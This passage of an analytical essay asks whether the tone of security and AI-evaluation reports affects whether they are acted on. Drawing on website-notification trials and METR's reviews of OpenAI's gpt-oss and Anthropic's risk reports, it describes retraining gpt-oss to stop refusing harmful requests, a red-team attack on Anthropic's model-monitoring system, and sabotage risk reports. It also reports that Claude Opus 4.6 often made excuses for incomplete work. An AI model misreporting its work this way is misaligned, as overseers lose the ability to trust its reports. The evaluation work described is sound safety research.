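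Much of the framing effect probably came from information rather than tone. An owner who learns that a setting is illegal has a new reason to change it, as does an executive who learns that a finding is critical and has a deadline. The fines were also a potential loss, which can tempt people to gamble, but owners had no reason to gamble because the fix cost almost nothing. Of the owners who complied, 36% did so by removing Google Analytics, and 19.5% of those who answered a later survey had not known that their site used it.

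The asterisks in the table mark two groups that received the wrong reminder. The researchers mistakenly mentioned fines in all of the law group's reminder letters, even to owners whose first letter had not mentioned them. Among owners who had yet to act, 45.3% of those who had read about fines from the start fixed the fault after the reminder, but only about 30% of those who first read about them in the reminder did. Maass and colleagues were not sure why, but they learned that some recipients had recognised later messages and stopped reading them closely. If that is the reason, a tester who follows a gentle report with a firmer one may find that the developer has already decided from the first how seriously to take the second.

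### Trusting the message and acting on it

After the study, the researchers told the owners about it and surveyed 477 of them. About 69% agreed that the message had seemed trustworthy. Owners trusted the law group most and the private citizen least, yet the citizen's messages led to about as many fixes as the computer scientists'. They also trusted emails and letters about equally, although letters led to more fixes. Spam filters may explain part of that difference.

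Maass and colleagues suggest that owners suspected a private citizen of preparing legal action, since few people would otherwise mail a stranger a letter about a website setting, but they did not collect data on this. Whatever the reason, the survey would have been a poor guide to which sender to use. Acceptance again failed to match action, and here the researchers measured both in the same trial.

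The owners disagreed about what makes a message trustworthy. Nearly half of those who named a reason for trust mentioned the university, about a third said they could verify the claim, and a fifth liked that the sender didn't threaten them or demand money. Others distrusted the message because of its layout or wording, and 12 people were suspicious because it came as a letter. These answers come from people willing to respond to another message from the researchers, so the most distrustful owners are probably missing.

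Of the 764 recipients who contacted the researchers, across all versions of the message, 260 thanked them and 19 complained. One recipient offered the login details for the web server so that the researchers could make the change themselves, "if it is that important to you". The messages about fines seem to have caused little of the resentment that advocates of softer wording fear, at least when the fault was undeniable and easy to fix.

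### Hacked sites, where framing made no clear difference

Hennig, Veit and colleagues (2026) studied a more serious problem in *I believe it’s incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*. Attackers had altered German websites so that people who reached them through certain search results landed on fake pharmacies, casinos or shops. Visitors who typed in the address saw nothing wrong, so an owner could easily miss the attack.

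Between April 2022 and November 2023, the researchers arranged for 581 owners to receive an email and kept another 205 as a control group. Each email came from a university, the owner's hosting company or Germany's federal computer emergency response team (CERT). Some emails only described the problem and asked the owner to fix it. Others also warned of a technical consequence, such as the hosting company suspending the site, or of damage to the site's reputation. Owners who had neither replied nor fixed the fault got a reminder after two weeks.

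After eight weeks, 42% of the notified owners had fixed their sites. Neither the sender nor the framing made a significant difference, alone or in combination. The average time to repair, counted over 56 days, was 39 to 43 days for every framing and about 52 days for the control group.

Hennig and colleagues agree with Maass and colleagues that writing to owners works, but they found that no wording worked better than the others. One likely reason is that they didn't include a legal framing. They considered one, but the grounds for holding hacked owners liable were vague, and they didn't want to frighten people. The repair was also harder than changing a setting, so a better reason to act may have had less effect on owners who didn't know how to make the repair.

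The later trial was also much smaller, with only 334 sites left for comparing framings after the researchers excluded those whose status was unclear. A rough calculation from their published intervals suggests that the reputational warning could have sped up repairs by as much as ten days or slowed them by about three, so the trial can't rule out a useful effect of framing. Its evidence on the effect of the sender is weaker still, because hosting companies wrote only to their own customers, who may differ from other site owners.

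Maass and colleagues suggested that owners respond to senders who could plausibly impose consequences, but one detail counts against this explanation. Hosting companies can take a site down, yet when they were the senders, the technical warning led to fewer fixes than the other two framings. This could be chance, since only 54 owners were in that group. Or a threat to suspend a website may look too much like the fraudulent emails that owners have learned to ignore.

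The interviews support that possibility. The researchers telephoned owners who had not fixed their sites and interviewed 42 of them. Fourteen had not knowingly received the email, and 11 of those who had read it took it for spam. One said that messages marked "important" tend to get thrown out because they usually aren't important. Nine did not think the problem deserved immediate action, including someone at a web agency who was too busy with clients' sites to look after the agency's own. Another 11 believed they had already fixed it.

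Hennig and colleagues recommend testing "encouraging framings", such as telling owners that a repair protects other people. That would come closer to testing a positive summary, though encouraging owners to act differs from praising what they have already done.

### Where the reports were lost

The biggest problem in these campaigns is that few people read the reports. In early 2016, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues tried to alert the operators of 35,832 vulnerable websites (*Hey, You Have a Problem*). They sent messages to standard addresses such as "webmaster", the contacts in domain registration records, hosting companies, and trusted intermediaries such as national CERTs. Each message included a way to retrieve a full technical report.

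Somebody opened the report for only 2,064 of the sites, or 5.8%. Many emails bounced, and the researchers never learned what happened to the message for more than half of the sites they tried to contact directly. Contacting intermediaries often worked no better. The five hosting companies responsible for the most sites in the trial, 2,082 in all, opened none of the reports.

About 40% of opened reports led to a fix. The table uses these figures to estimate what a better tone could add, assuming for illustration that it would raise this share to 50%.

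| Scenario | Reports read | Readers who fix the fault | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the trial | 2,064 | 40% | 826 |
| Better tone | 2,064 | 50% | 1,032 |
| Twice as many readers | 4,128 | 40% | 1,651 |
| Everybody reads | 35,832 | 40% | 14,333 |
| Everybody reads, better tone | 35,832 | 50% | 17,916 |

In the actual trial, the better tone would have led to fixes at 206 more sites, about 0.6% of the total. Even if every reader had fixed the fault, that would have added fixes at only about another 3.5% of the sites. If everybody had read the report, the same improvement in tone would have led to fixes at 3,583 more sites, about 17 times as many, and bad wording would have done correspondingly more harm.

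These figures are rough because some operators fixed the fault after reading only the email, and some who opened the report would have fixed it anyway. Most of the sites ran WordPress, a popular program for building websites. During the trial, the fault disappeared from 23.3% of the WordPress sites in the control group, largely through routine updates, compared with 25.8% of those whose operators were notified. People who open a report are also probably keener than average, so 40% would be an optimistic estimate for all operators.

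The calculation also leaves out how the tone of a first line can affect whether people keep reading. An operator in a later survey by the same team complained that supposed security alerts are "usually a veiled sales pitch for something like SEO services". A message that opens with compliments about the website could easily sound like such a pitch.

Operators of a smaller set of sites in the 2016 trial were in a position closer to that of an AI developer. These popular sites had faults of their own that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had reported before, so somebody had to develop a fix. In the control group, 2.2% fixed the faults, compared with 12.6% of those notified. The reports mattered more when operators could not have learned of the problem elsewhere. But the faults on nine of the affected sites came from a single shared script, and its repair inflated the notified groups'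 results.

### A friendlier first message

In 2017 the same team ran the only one of these trials that deliberately varied tone. For *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues contacted operators about outdated WordPress installations and publicly accessible Git repositories, the folders where programmers keep their code and its history. Most operators got an email that listed the problem and linked to a full report. A smaller group got a friendlier, non-technical message in which the researchers said they had found a security issue and asked whom to tell.

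| | Standard plain email | Friendly message | No message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git: obtained the report | 11.8% | 13.1% | – |
| Git: fixed the fault | 25.8% | 20.4% | 13.0% |
| WordPress: obtained the report | 7.7% | 9.4% | – |
| WordPress: fixed the fault | 16.2% | 15.9% | 14.2% |

The friendly message led slightly more people to obtain the report but did not produce more fixes. For Git, it produced fewer fixes than any other version, although chance could explain the gap after allowing for the number of versions tested. The comparison of report access also favors the friendly message, because the researchers counted every report they sent in reply, whether or not the operator read it.

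Missing information explains the friendly email's weaker result better than its tone does. Unlike the standard email, it didn't tell operators enough to act on without the report. Among Git operators who obtained the report, 77% of the friendly group and 78% of the standard group fixed the fault. Among those who never obtained it, by subtraction, about 19% of the standard group fixed the fault, compared with 12% of the friendly group, which is about the same as with no message.

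This is the best evidence from the website trials that testers shouldn't leave out the finding to make room for pleasantries. It isn't evidence against opening courteously and then giving the complete technical details, because nobody tested that.

The kind of fault mattered far more than the style of the message. Across the six versions of the message, 73% to 81% of operators who obtained the report fixed the Git fault, but only 33% to 42% fixed the WordPress one. This may be because Git users are more skilled. When the researchers later asked 360 WordPress operators why they had read the report and done nothing, only 15 replied, six of whom didn't think a fix was necessary. Those six understood the finding but disagreed about its importance, as developers often do.

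Zeng, Li and colleagues, in *Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale*, also found that wording had no significant effect. They wrote to operators whose encrypted connections were badly set up, stressing either the harm to visitors or the technical details, and using either general or specific subject lines. In a separate campaign, they warned operators whose security certificates browsers would soon stop accepting. Hennig and colleagues report that about 90% of sites had replaced the certificates after 40 days, whether or not they had received the warning. Browser makers had announced the change publicly and had the power to carry it out, so an extra email had no detectable effect.

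### A developer that asked for the report

An AI developer that commissions an evaluation differs from these website operators in ways that make tone both more and less important. It knows the testers, expects their report and has presumably assigned someone to read it. Spam filters and wrong addresses hardly matter, so the relevant rows of the table on lost reports are the last two, where a change in tone affects many more fixes. But reports can still get lost inside the company. A manager who doesn't pass on a red-team report is an intermediary, like the hosting companies that never opened the reports sent to them.

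A developer that asks for criticism may also be more willing than most to act on it. Zeng and colleagues sent some of their messages through Search Console, a free Google service that site owners join to receive reports about their own sites. For three of the four faults, registered sites were about 1.2 to 1.5 times as likely as unregistered sites to fix the problem, whether or not the researchers had contacted them. So if developers fix most of what commissioned evaluators report, that may be because companies that commission evaluations are more willing to make fixes, not because of how the evaluators write.

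The website operators, however, had much less to lose by agreeing than an AI developer would. Maass and colleagues chose a fault that they could detect with certainty and that owners had no reason to keep. Half of the owners who used the researchers' online checking tool and fixed the fault did so within about two hours of their first check. A developer may need weeks to retrain a model, and can then argue about whether the fault is gone. If the invented email assistant leaks messages in 31 of 50 trials before a repair and 4 of 50 afterward, the engineers may consider it fixed when the testers don't.

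Testers could borrow the legal framing where a law applies. Those examining the email assistant could say that sending users' private messages to strangers may breach the GDPR. The company's lawyers would probably read the finding too, and they may be able to delay a launch when an engineer can't. But a contracted evaluator is a less plausible legal threat than an unknown law group, and for many safety findings there is no clear rule to cite. Legal pressure can also make companies overreact. Maass and colleagues note that fear of copyright claims has led companies to block material unnecessarily, and a nervous developer might similarly disable a harmless feature instead of fixing the faulty one.

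Independent researchers who write to an AI company uninvited are in much the same position as the people who wrote to website owners. They would probably gain more from having a working contact than from complimenting the company.

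## OpenAI's gpt-oss: what became of 17 recommendations

Few of the website operators had asked for a report, but OpenAI asked for one in 2025, before it released its model gpt-oss-120b. The company and one of its reviewers later published accounts of which recommendations OpenAI had followed, so outsiders can count them.

gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download it, run it on their own computers and train it further. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company can't add safeguards or withdraw access after such a release, even if attackers retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

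OpenAI therefore tried the attack itself. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained copies of the model to comply with harmful requests and to do better on biology and cybersecurity tests. OpenAI wanted to know whether a skilled attacker could bring the model up to "High", the capability rating at which its Preparedness Framework requires strong safeguards before release. It asked three outside reviewers to criticise the method: the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang.

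### A review with a deadline

According to METR, whose account needed OpenAI's approval, OpenAI wanted recommendations about catastrophic risk that would improve its tests or add new ones. They also had to be feasible within 14 business days, using data the company could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. A recommendation to delay the release by six months would have been out of scope.

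OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company asked outsiders to check its method rather than run their own tests because few organisations other than the major AI developers have the infrastructure and expertise for experiments on this scale.

The reviewers read an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and records of tests on o4-mini, another OpenAI model. They also had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b afterwards, so adopting a recommendation often meant changing work the researchers had not yet done.

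METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. The recommendations went to the researchers and to the Safety Advisory Group, the senior staff who advise OpenAI's leadership on releases.

### What OpenAI adopted

METR later checked the published paper to see what had changed. The table shows how many recommendations METR classed as implemented. The figures for recommendations that were not high-urgency are the totals minus the high-urgency figures.

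| Category | High-urgency | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | – | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 3 of 11 | 8 of 17 |

METR made four urgent requests about elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. In response, OpenAI added training data that more closely resembled one of its key tests, described the attacker it had in mind, reported how much refusals affected the results, and plotted how scores changed with more computing effort. It also corrected a version of that test that had overestimated models' performance, and reran all the models.

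Correcting the test made the models look less dangerous, so OpenAI had little reason to resist that change. The extra training data, however, was meant to make the retrained copies more capable, which could have brought them closer to a High rating.

METR understood OpenAI to be counting 9 of the 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to 8. OpenAI's model card gives totals only for all three reviewers together. The extra one is probably METR's request for clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI says in the card that it "clarified the preparedness criteria", while METR considers the request only partly addressed.

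### Urgent recommendations and the rest

By METR's count, OpenAI implemented 83% of the high-urgency recommendations and 27% of the others. If OpenAI had chosen at random which eight recommendations to implement, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 20 (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p = 0.0498).

Reclassifying a single recommendation could change that result. If the criteria count as adopted, as OpenAI claims, p falls to 0.009. If METR had instead classed one more of the less urgent recommendations as implemented, p would be 0.13.

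Some of the gap may also reflect the subject of METR's urgent recommendations. Four of the six concerned elicitation, the category in which OpenAI adopted the most. If OpenAI had adopted as many recommendations from each category as it actually did, but picked them at random, it would still have adopted at least five of the six urgent ones about one time in seven.

OpenAI's figures for all three reviewers show a similar pattern. The company acted on 9 of 12 high-urgency recommendations and on 2 of the other 10 (p = 0.03). These figures include METR's recommendations, so they are not independent confirmation.

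This is what we would expect if labels help engineers rank findings, but there are other explanations. Reviewers who know the company has 14 business days will probably mark as urgent whatever it must do before the release and can finish in time. They will also mark the most important recommendations, which the engineers might have recognised as important without a label. METR's account doesn't give criteria for "high-urgency", so the label is looser than a severity rating.

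Tone is unlikely to explain the difference between the 83% and 27% adoption rates, because all 17 recommendations came from one METR review. If the review began with praise, OpenAI read that praise before both the recommendations it adopted and those it rejected. A warmer or colder review might have changed the total number adopted, but there is no second review to compare it with. When fixes follow a polite report, the reason may be what the report asked for rather than its tone.

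### Why OpenAI said no

OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting three recommendations, all of which it described as high-urgency.

One recommendation was to give the model several attempts at each task in every test and keep the best one. OpenAI answered that it had partly done this elsewhere and expected little benefit from repeating everything. Its own results give some support to that expectation. In cybersecurity, none of the additional methods that Wallace and colleagues tried raised scores by more than four percentage points.

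Another recommendation was to estimate how far open models could fill the gaps left by closed models' refusals. OpenAI replied that in most of its tests, closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions, so the comparison would reveal little about malicious requests.

OpenAI also declined to drop a test called ProtocolQA from its criteria for a High rating. In this test, models look for mistakes in laboratory instructions. The objection was that it covers the real risk imperfectly. OpenAI said the test provided "a unique safety signal" and that wider changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release.

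Keeping ProtocolQA may have mattered more than this answer suggests. METR notes that o3, an earlier model close to the High threshold, had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. So dropping it might have moved o3 closer to a High rating. OpenAI may still have been right to keep the test, and it added a similar one on which o3 also falls short of the experts. But outsiders can't tell how much the decision mattered unless they know which tests a model has to pass, and by how much, to be rated High.

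All three answers are about how much OpenAI would learn or what the release process covered. None mentions the reviewers' manner or motives, but a company would be unlikely to publish such a reason even if it had one.

The published counts are slightly inconsistent. METR reports that OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of its urgent recommendations, so the three rejected ones presumably came from SecureBio or Kang. If no recommendations overlapped, those two reviewers made only 5 of the 22. Even if they marked all five as high-urgency, the high-urgency total would be 11, not 12. OpenAI also claims 11 implemented items but lists ten in the card. Somebody may have merged or split a few items, but with numbers this small, one item can change whether a result looks significant.

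OpenAI later wrote that it had provided reasons for the recommendations it did not adopt, but it explained only 3 of the 11 in the model card. METR says that OpenAI gave it reasons too, so the company may have explained others in private.

### The criteria for a High rating

METR wanted OpenAI to state clearly what would make a model High and to justify those criteria. METR's job was to check whether the justification was clear, not whether it was correct.

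On one of OpenAI's multiple-choice tests, every model scored below the experts' consensus answers (80%) but above an expert at the 80th percentile (63%). Whether the models matched the experts therefore depends on which baseline OpenAI uses, and that choice could change how a model is rated. OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss also relied on a comparison with o3, which it had already judged to be below High. The retrained copies of gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests. Outsiders can compare the published scores, but they have to trust OpenAI's judgment that o3 is below High.

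OpenAI replied that it rates models through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. METR raised the matter again after seeing the published paper. OpenAI then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

The one urgent recommendation that OpenAI did not fully carry out may have required the least work. An extra test takes computing time and somebody to run it, whereas OpenAI could have published existing thresholds in an afternoon. A wish to keep the thresholds from the public doesn't explain why OpenAI withheld them from its reviewer, METR, which had already signed a nondisclosure agreement.

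Part of the difficulty was probably that different people had to agree. Researchers can add a test to their own experiment, but the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership decide whether to commit the company to a rule about releases.

OpenAI would also have given up more by publishing its criteria than by adding a test. Executives can decide how much weight to give a new test result, but a published threshold would limit their discretion for this model and later ones. The limit would be especially strict for an open-weight model. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, but Wallace and colleagues found that further training could bring gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero. If a model like this crossed a published threshold, OpenAI would find it very hard to release the weights without breaking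 its own rules, and anyone could cite the threshold to show the violation.

There are reasonable arguments against fixed thresholds. Test scores are imperfect evidence of danger, and a company that had promised to act on the faulty version of ProtocolQA would have had to act on an error. Relying on judgement instead can also make a company more cautious. OpenAI says it has treated some models as having crossed a threshold, without direct evidence that they had, because it could not rule it out.

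METR's suggested compromise would address much of this. A developer could update its thresholds regularly, as long as it showed them to the public or to outside reviewers before running the relevant tests. This would let it correct a faulty test without letting it choose the threshold after seeing the score.

Opening the review with more praise would probably not have helped METR get the criteria. OpenAI does not seem to have taken offence at the request or denied that the criteria mattered, and it counts the recommendation as implemented. Praise also would not have given the researchers the authority to publish the thresholds.

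OpenAI has since said a little more about how it rates models. Its Frontier Governance Framework, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, refers to "pre-determined" levels of performance that may indicate that a model has crossed a threshold. But it describes the risk tiers in words, and the final decision still rests on judgement. The criteria may yet change, because Constantin reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cybersecurity.

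## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports: agreement with graded criticism

METR's work for Anthropic is broader than its review of OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, in which it gave no opinion on whether OpenAI should release the model. Anthropic argues in its risk reports that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe, and METR judges both the argument and the conclusion. In each of the three such reviews it published between October 2025 and May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but criticised the argument for it.

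METR's agreement is a positive summary, but it contains no compliments and METR could not honestly have left it out.

### Separate verdicts

METR picks out the main claims in a risk report and assesses each in up to three ways. It judges whether Anthropic presents its evidence clearly and shares what it easily could (adequacy of information), and whether the reasoning supports the claim (analytical rigour). It also says whether it believes the claim, based on evidence from any source.

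METR also rates the severity of every disagreement. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the key conclusion, while a critical issue probably would. None of the three reviews contains a critical issue.

These ratings have published criteria, unlike the "high-urgency" label in the OpenAI review. But the criteria concern whether the conclusion is wrong, not how bad the argument is. A reviewer who already knew the conclusion was right could rate even a hopeless argument for it no higher than "significant".

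### The survey of 16 employees

METR's May 2026 review covers the section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) about AI that automates research and development. Anthropic feared that such AI could upset the balance of power between countries, or speed up AI progress so much that many other risks arrive at once. It rated the current risk "very low" because Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not fully automate this work.

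Anthropic was running out of tests that could rule out that Opus 4.6 matched an entry-level researcher. The model had come close to the maximum score on most of one internal set of research tasks. On another it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 at which the test could no longer rule this out. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, which asked whether better tools and software around the model would more likely than not let it replace an entry-level researcher within three months. "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined", Anthropic reported.

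Their first answers had been more divided. Quoting Anthropic's documentation for the model, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) pointed out in March that three of the 16 had said it was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five people and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

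In later correspondence, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The company thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) proposes a more accurate summary, in which fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

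The miscount is the plainest error in the section, but the range of answers employees could choose from is a more important problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 2% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. If all 16 had privately thought 45%, Anthropic could have published the same sentence, and a 45% chance of this happening within three months is poor support for a rating of "very low".

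METR also thought the survey encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic told employees at the start that it would use the survey to help rule ASL-4, the next safety level, in or out. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic then followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no reason to think the company had pressed these employees hard, but it had read only summaries of the conversations. It rated the framing, the follow-up and the small sample as minor issues. A significant issue, in METR's view, was that people may be bad at judging how AI affects their own work, as it had learned from its experiments with software developers.

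Two more significant issues were unrelated to the survey. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for other fields without arguing that AI would automate AI research before, say, weapons research. It had also considered only full automation, although AI could speed up research enormously while people still chose its direction. Anthropic would find the second point hard to dismiss, because the same section of its report repeats its recommendation that the industry prepare for models that "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams.

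METR wrote that if it had only Anthropic's evidence to go on, it would probably disagree that the risk was very low. It agreed because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

### Two versions of one review

METR started work on 6 March, sent Anthropic an itemised list of disagreements on 25 March, and sent a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it sent two finished versions. The original review covers Anthropic's text as it stood that day, and the updated review allows for corrections METR expected the company to make. METR published both in May and recommended the original to readers.

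METR's original review lists five significant and four minor issues, and the updated version lists four significant and three minor ones. METR dropped the significant issue about the miscount and a minor one about a missing word. The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model, and Anthropic had left out "modest", which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

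Anthropic could fix both by editing a sentence. Fixing the other seven issues would take a new survey, more evidence or a better argument. Anthropic also couldn't dispute the miscount once it had disclosed the facts, but a company can argue indefinitely about whether its staff are good forecasters.

The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic ever published the corrections. On 8 May, METR wrote only that it expected them, so it evidently had reason to think that Anthropic accepted the finding. Anthropic's (2026) log of changes to its safety policy had no entry for a revised report by 29 April, but that was only two days after METR sent its reviews. METR had promised a further review only if the new text materially changed its opinions, so readers couldn't rely on it to announce a routine correction. If the miscount was on the list of 25 March, Anthropic left a sentence it knew to be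 inaccurate in place for at least 33 days.

### What happened to the larger criticisms

METR's complaint about the survey in May repeated one from March, when it reviewed Anthropic's separate report on sabotage (harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative within an organisation). That report used the same 16 survey answers, and METR asked for a more rigorous way of ruling out dangerous capabilities. Anthropic probably had no time to run a better survey before its February risk report, because METR sent its first draft of the sabotage review only on 25 February. The next risk report, in August, is a fairer test of whether Anthropic acts on the criticism.

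By August, Anthropic was seeing signs that its models were getting faster at automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. METR had argued that acceleration mattered even without full automation, so Anthropic was at least reporting on the right thing. But Anthropic had already been watching for acceleration in February, so METR may have had no influence on that reporting.

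The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complained that Anthropic had in effect conceded several of his objections in the August report without changing its conclusions. A company could respond to METR's criticisms in the same way. This is easier when the reviewer agrees with the conclusion, because the company can accept every criticism and still have no reason to revise its rating.

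Since 29 April, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, to request outside reviews of risk reports. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust did not request one for August. The rule took effect two days after METR delivered its May reviews, but Anthropic does not connect the two in its log. On 2 April, the company clarified that its threshold for AI research concerns a doubling in the speed of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. The clarification came eight days after METR's list of disagreements, but Anthropic credited "readers" of the policy.

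On 11 May, METR (2026) took up part of the problem itself by publishing a survey of how people use AI at work, which it described as larger and more detailed than surveys like Anthropic's. The survey asked about the value people gain from AI tools, with estimates for 2025, 2026 and 2027. That could help track acceleration, but it can't show whether a model could replace a researcher at Anthropic.

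The clearest case of action followed hands-on testing. A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own models and found several new weaknesses, according to the security blog rud.is (2026). Anthropic had fixed some of them by August. METR's March review had also recommended more such testing and much wider monitoring, but rud.is reports that the monitoring still did not cover everything. The testing may have led to fixes, while the criticism of the survey produced at most two edited sentences, because engineers can repair a demonstrated weakness without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

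### Blunter summaries and fewer corrections

METR's summaries became harsher over the three reviews. In the October 2025 summary, METR found Anthropic's evidence on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "clearly presented in general" and the reasoning "mostly clear with a few issues". Its main disagreement only "slightly reduced" its confidence. METR ended the summary by agreeing that the risk was low and said this would also hold for similar future models.

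The March 2026 summary also opened its assessment with mild approval of how Anthropic presented the evidence. METR then agreed with the conclusion but added that several of the claims behind it "are weak without more analysis and experimentation". In May, METR began its assessment with "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" and stated its agreement only at the end, in a sentence that closed by calling the evidence inadequate. The October summary was close to a feedback sandwich, while the May one began and ended with criticism.

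The table shows how many issues METR listed before and after Anthropic's revisions. METR published the October figures. The others come from counting the issues in each updated review and adding the ones METR says it removed.

| Review | Significant issues | Minor issues | Fall in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 6 → 3 | 17 → 9 | 48% |
| March 2026 | 8 → 6 | 15 → 9 | 35% |
| May 2026 | 5 → 4 | 4 → 3 | 22% |

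Anthropic fixed fewer problems as METR became blunter, but there are better explanations for this than METR's tone. METR wrote its October summary after Anthropic had revised the report, so the corrections may have caused the mild wording. In the other two cases, METR published its summary of the uncorrected text. The later summaries may also have been blunter because Anthropic kept relying on a method METR had already criticised.

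The time available also differed. Anthropic's team prioritized completeness over speed in the first report and went through several rounds of revision with METR. In the March case, it returned a new version six days after receiving METR's draft. The May figures count corrections that METR only expected. Even without these differences, three reviews of different reports are too few for any pattern in the wording to prove much.

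The falling counts also overstate how much changed outside the documents. Anthropic's report originally said that Opus 4.6 did not seem to be actively hiding what it was doing. METR objected because the model often made excuses for incomplete work. METR dropped this issue after Anthropic corrected the text, but its updated review still lists the same behaviour among the things the model does wrong. METR dropped or downgraded other issues because Anthropic privately gave it information that answered them, so in those cases there may have been nothing to fix.

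METR's verdicts on individual claims changed even less. Both versions of the March review assess the same 15 claims. After the revisions, METR improved its verdicts on only one, about whether Anthropic's training was likely to produce models with dangerous goals. It kept its two main objections. It doubted that Anthropic's tests would catch every kind of misbehaviour, and it thought the company had too little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities.

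### Whether agreement made the criticism easier to accept

Anthropic's response to the first review is the best evidence that it did. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote that they largely agreed with METR's review and a second one by a team inside the company, and that they had substantially revised their account of how a model might cause harm. They also said the work had supported changes to how Anthropic trains models, intended to make the models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. In the pilot report itself, Anthropic wrote that its work with METR in particular had helped speed up some changes in its practices.

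Anthropic wrote that it did "not endorse every concern" and that more time and discussion might have settled some of the disagreements, but it preferred to publish without waiting for consensus. The response reads as if Anthropic trusted its critics. But METR had just told Anthropic that its conclusion was right, and nobody knows how Anthropic would have replied to a reviewer who said it was wrong.

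METR's questions may have mattered more than its overall judgment. Anthropic acknowledged in the pilot report that its staff had misunderstood one another about an aspect of training, and that this became clear only when METR asked about it. The miscounted survey answer also came out in correspondence. In both cases METR learned of the problem by asking for details, before anyone had read its summary. METR's agreement might still have helped if it made Anthropic more willing to answer, particularly as the company could have vetoed publication of the 2026 reviews.

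As in the OpenAI case, agreement can't explain which criticisms in a single review the company acted on, because METR's view of the conclusion was the same for all of them. In May, the two issues METR expected Anthropic to resolve were the two that needed only an edit.

### Who repeated the agreement and who repeated the criticism

Another reading is that METR's agreement let everyone ignore the rest of its review. Anthropic put the agreement first in its announcement of the pilot report. Bowman and colleagues wrote that both reviews "ultimately endorse our assessment of the level of risk", but the same sentence also mentions doubts about the argument and evidence, and they published the full reviews alongside. The summary is fair, but it leaves out how many issues METR raised and that METR considered three of them significant.

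PulseAugur, a site that publishes AI-written news digests, also leads its summary of METR's work with the agreement, then mentions areas where Anthropic's reasoning "could be strengthened". METR had called several claims weak, so a single summary made the criticism milder. The same might happen when a manager summarises a tester's finding for a director.

But careless or sensational summaries can also ignore METR's agreement instead of its criticism. The small site Foxxe Labs covered the March review under the headline *Major Safety Issues Found in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 Following Independent Review*. It reported that METR had found the model knowingly supporting the development of chemical weapons. METR was reviewing a report on sabotage, and its list of the model's clearly misaligned behaviour does not include chemical weapons.

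Both sites are obscure and discuss reviews other than the May one, which seems to have received little press attention. They can't show which mistake is more common, but they do show that separate verdicts prevent these mistakes only among people who read them.

It is also hard for corrections to reach people who saw the original claim. SmarterX, which publishes commentary on AI, told its readers in February that none of the 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The writer treated the survey with some caution, pointing out that the same people had reported productivity gains of up to 700%. But METR published its correction about three months later, and someone who had read only the February commentary would have no reason to look for it.

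### When the agreement rests on outside evidence

METR's agreement in May may also have made the flaws look less serious than they were. Under its criteria, METR couldn't call any flaw in Anthropic's argument critical, because it had its own reasons to believe the risk was very low. It said that without outside evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have rated some issues as critical if the answers had not reassured it. Readers who look only at METR's table, which lists "Significant issue(s)" next to "Agree", will miss this.

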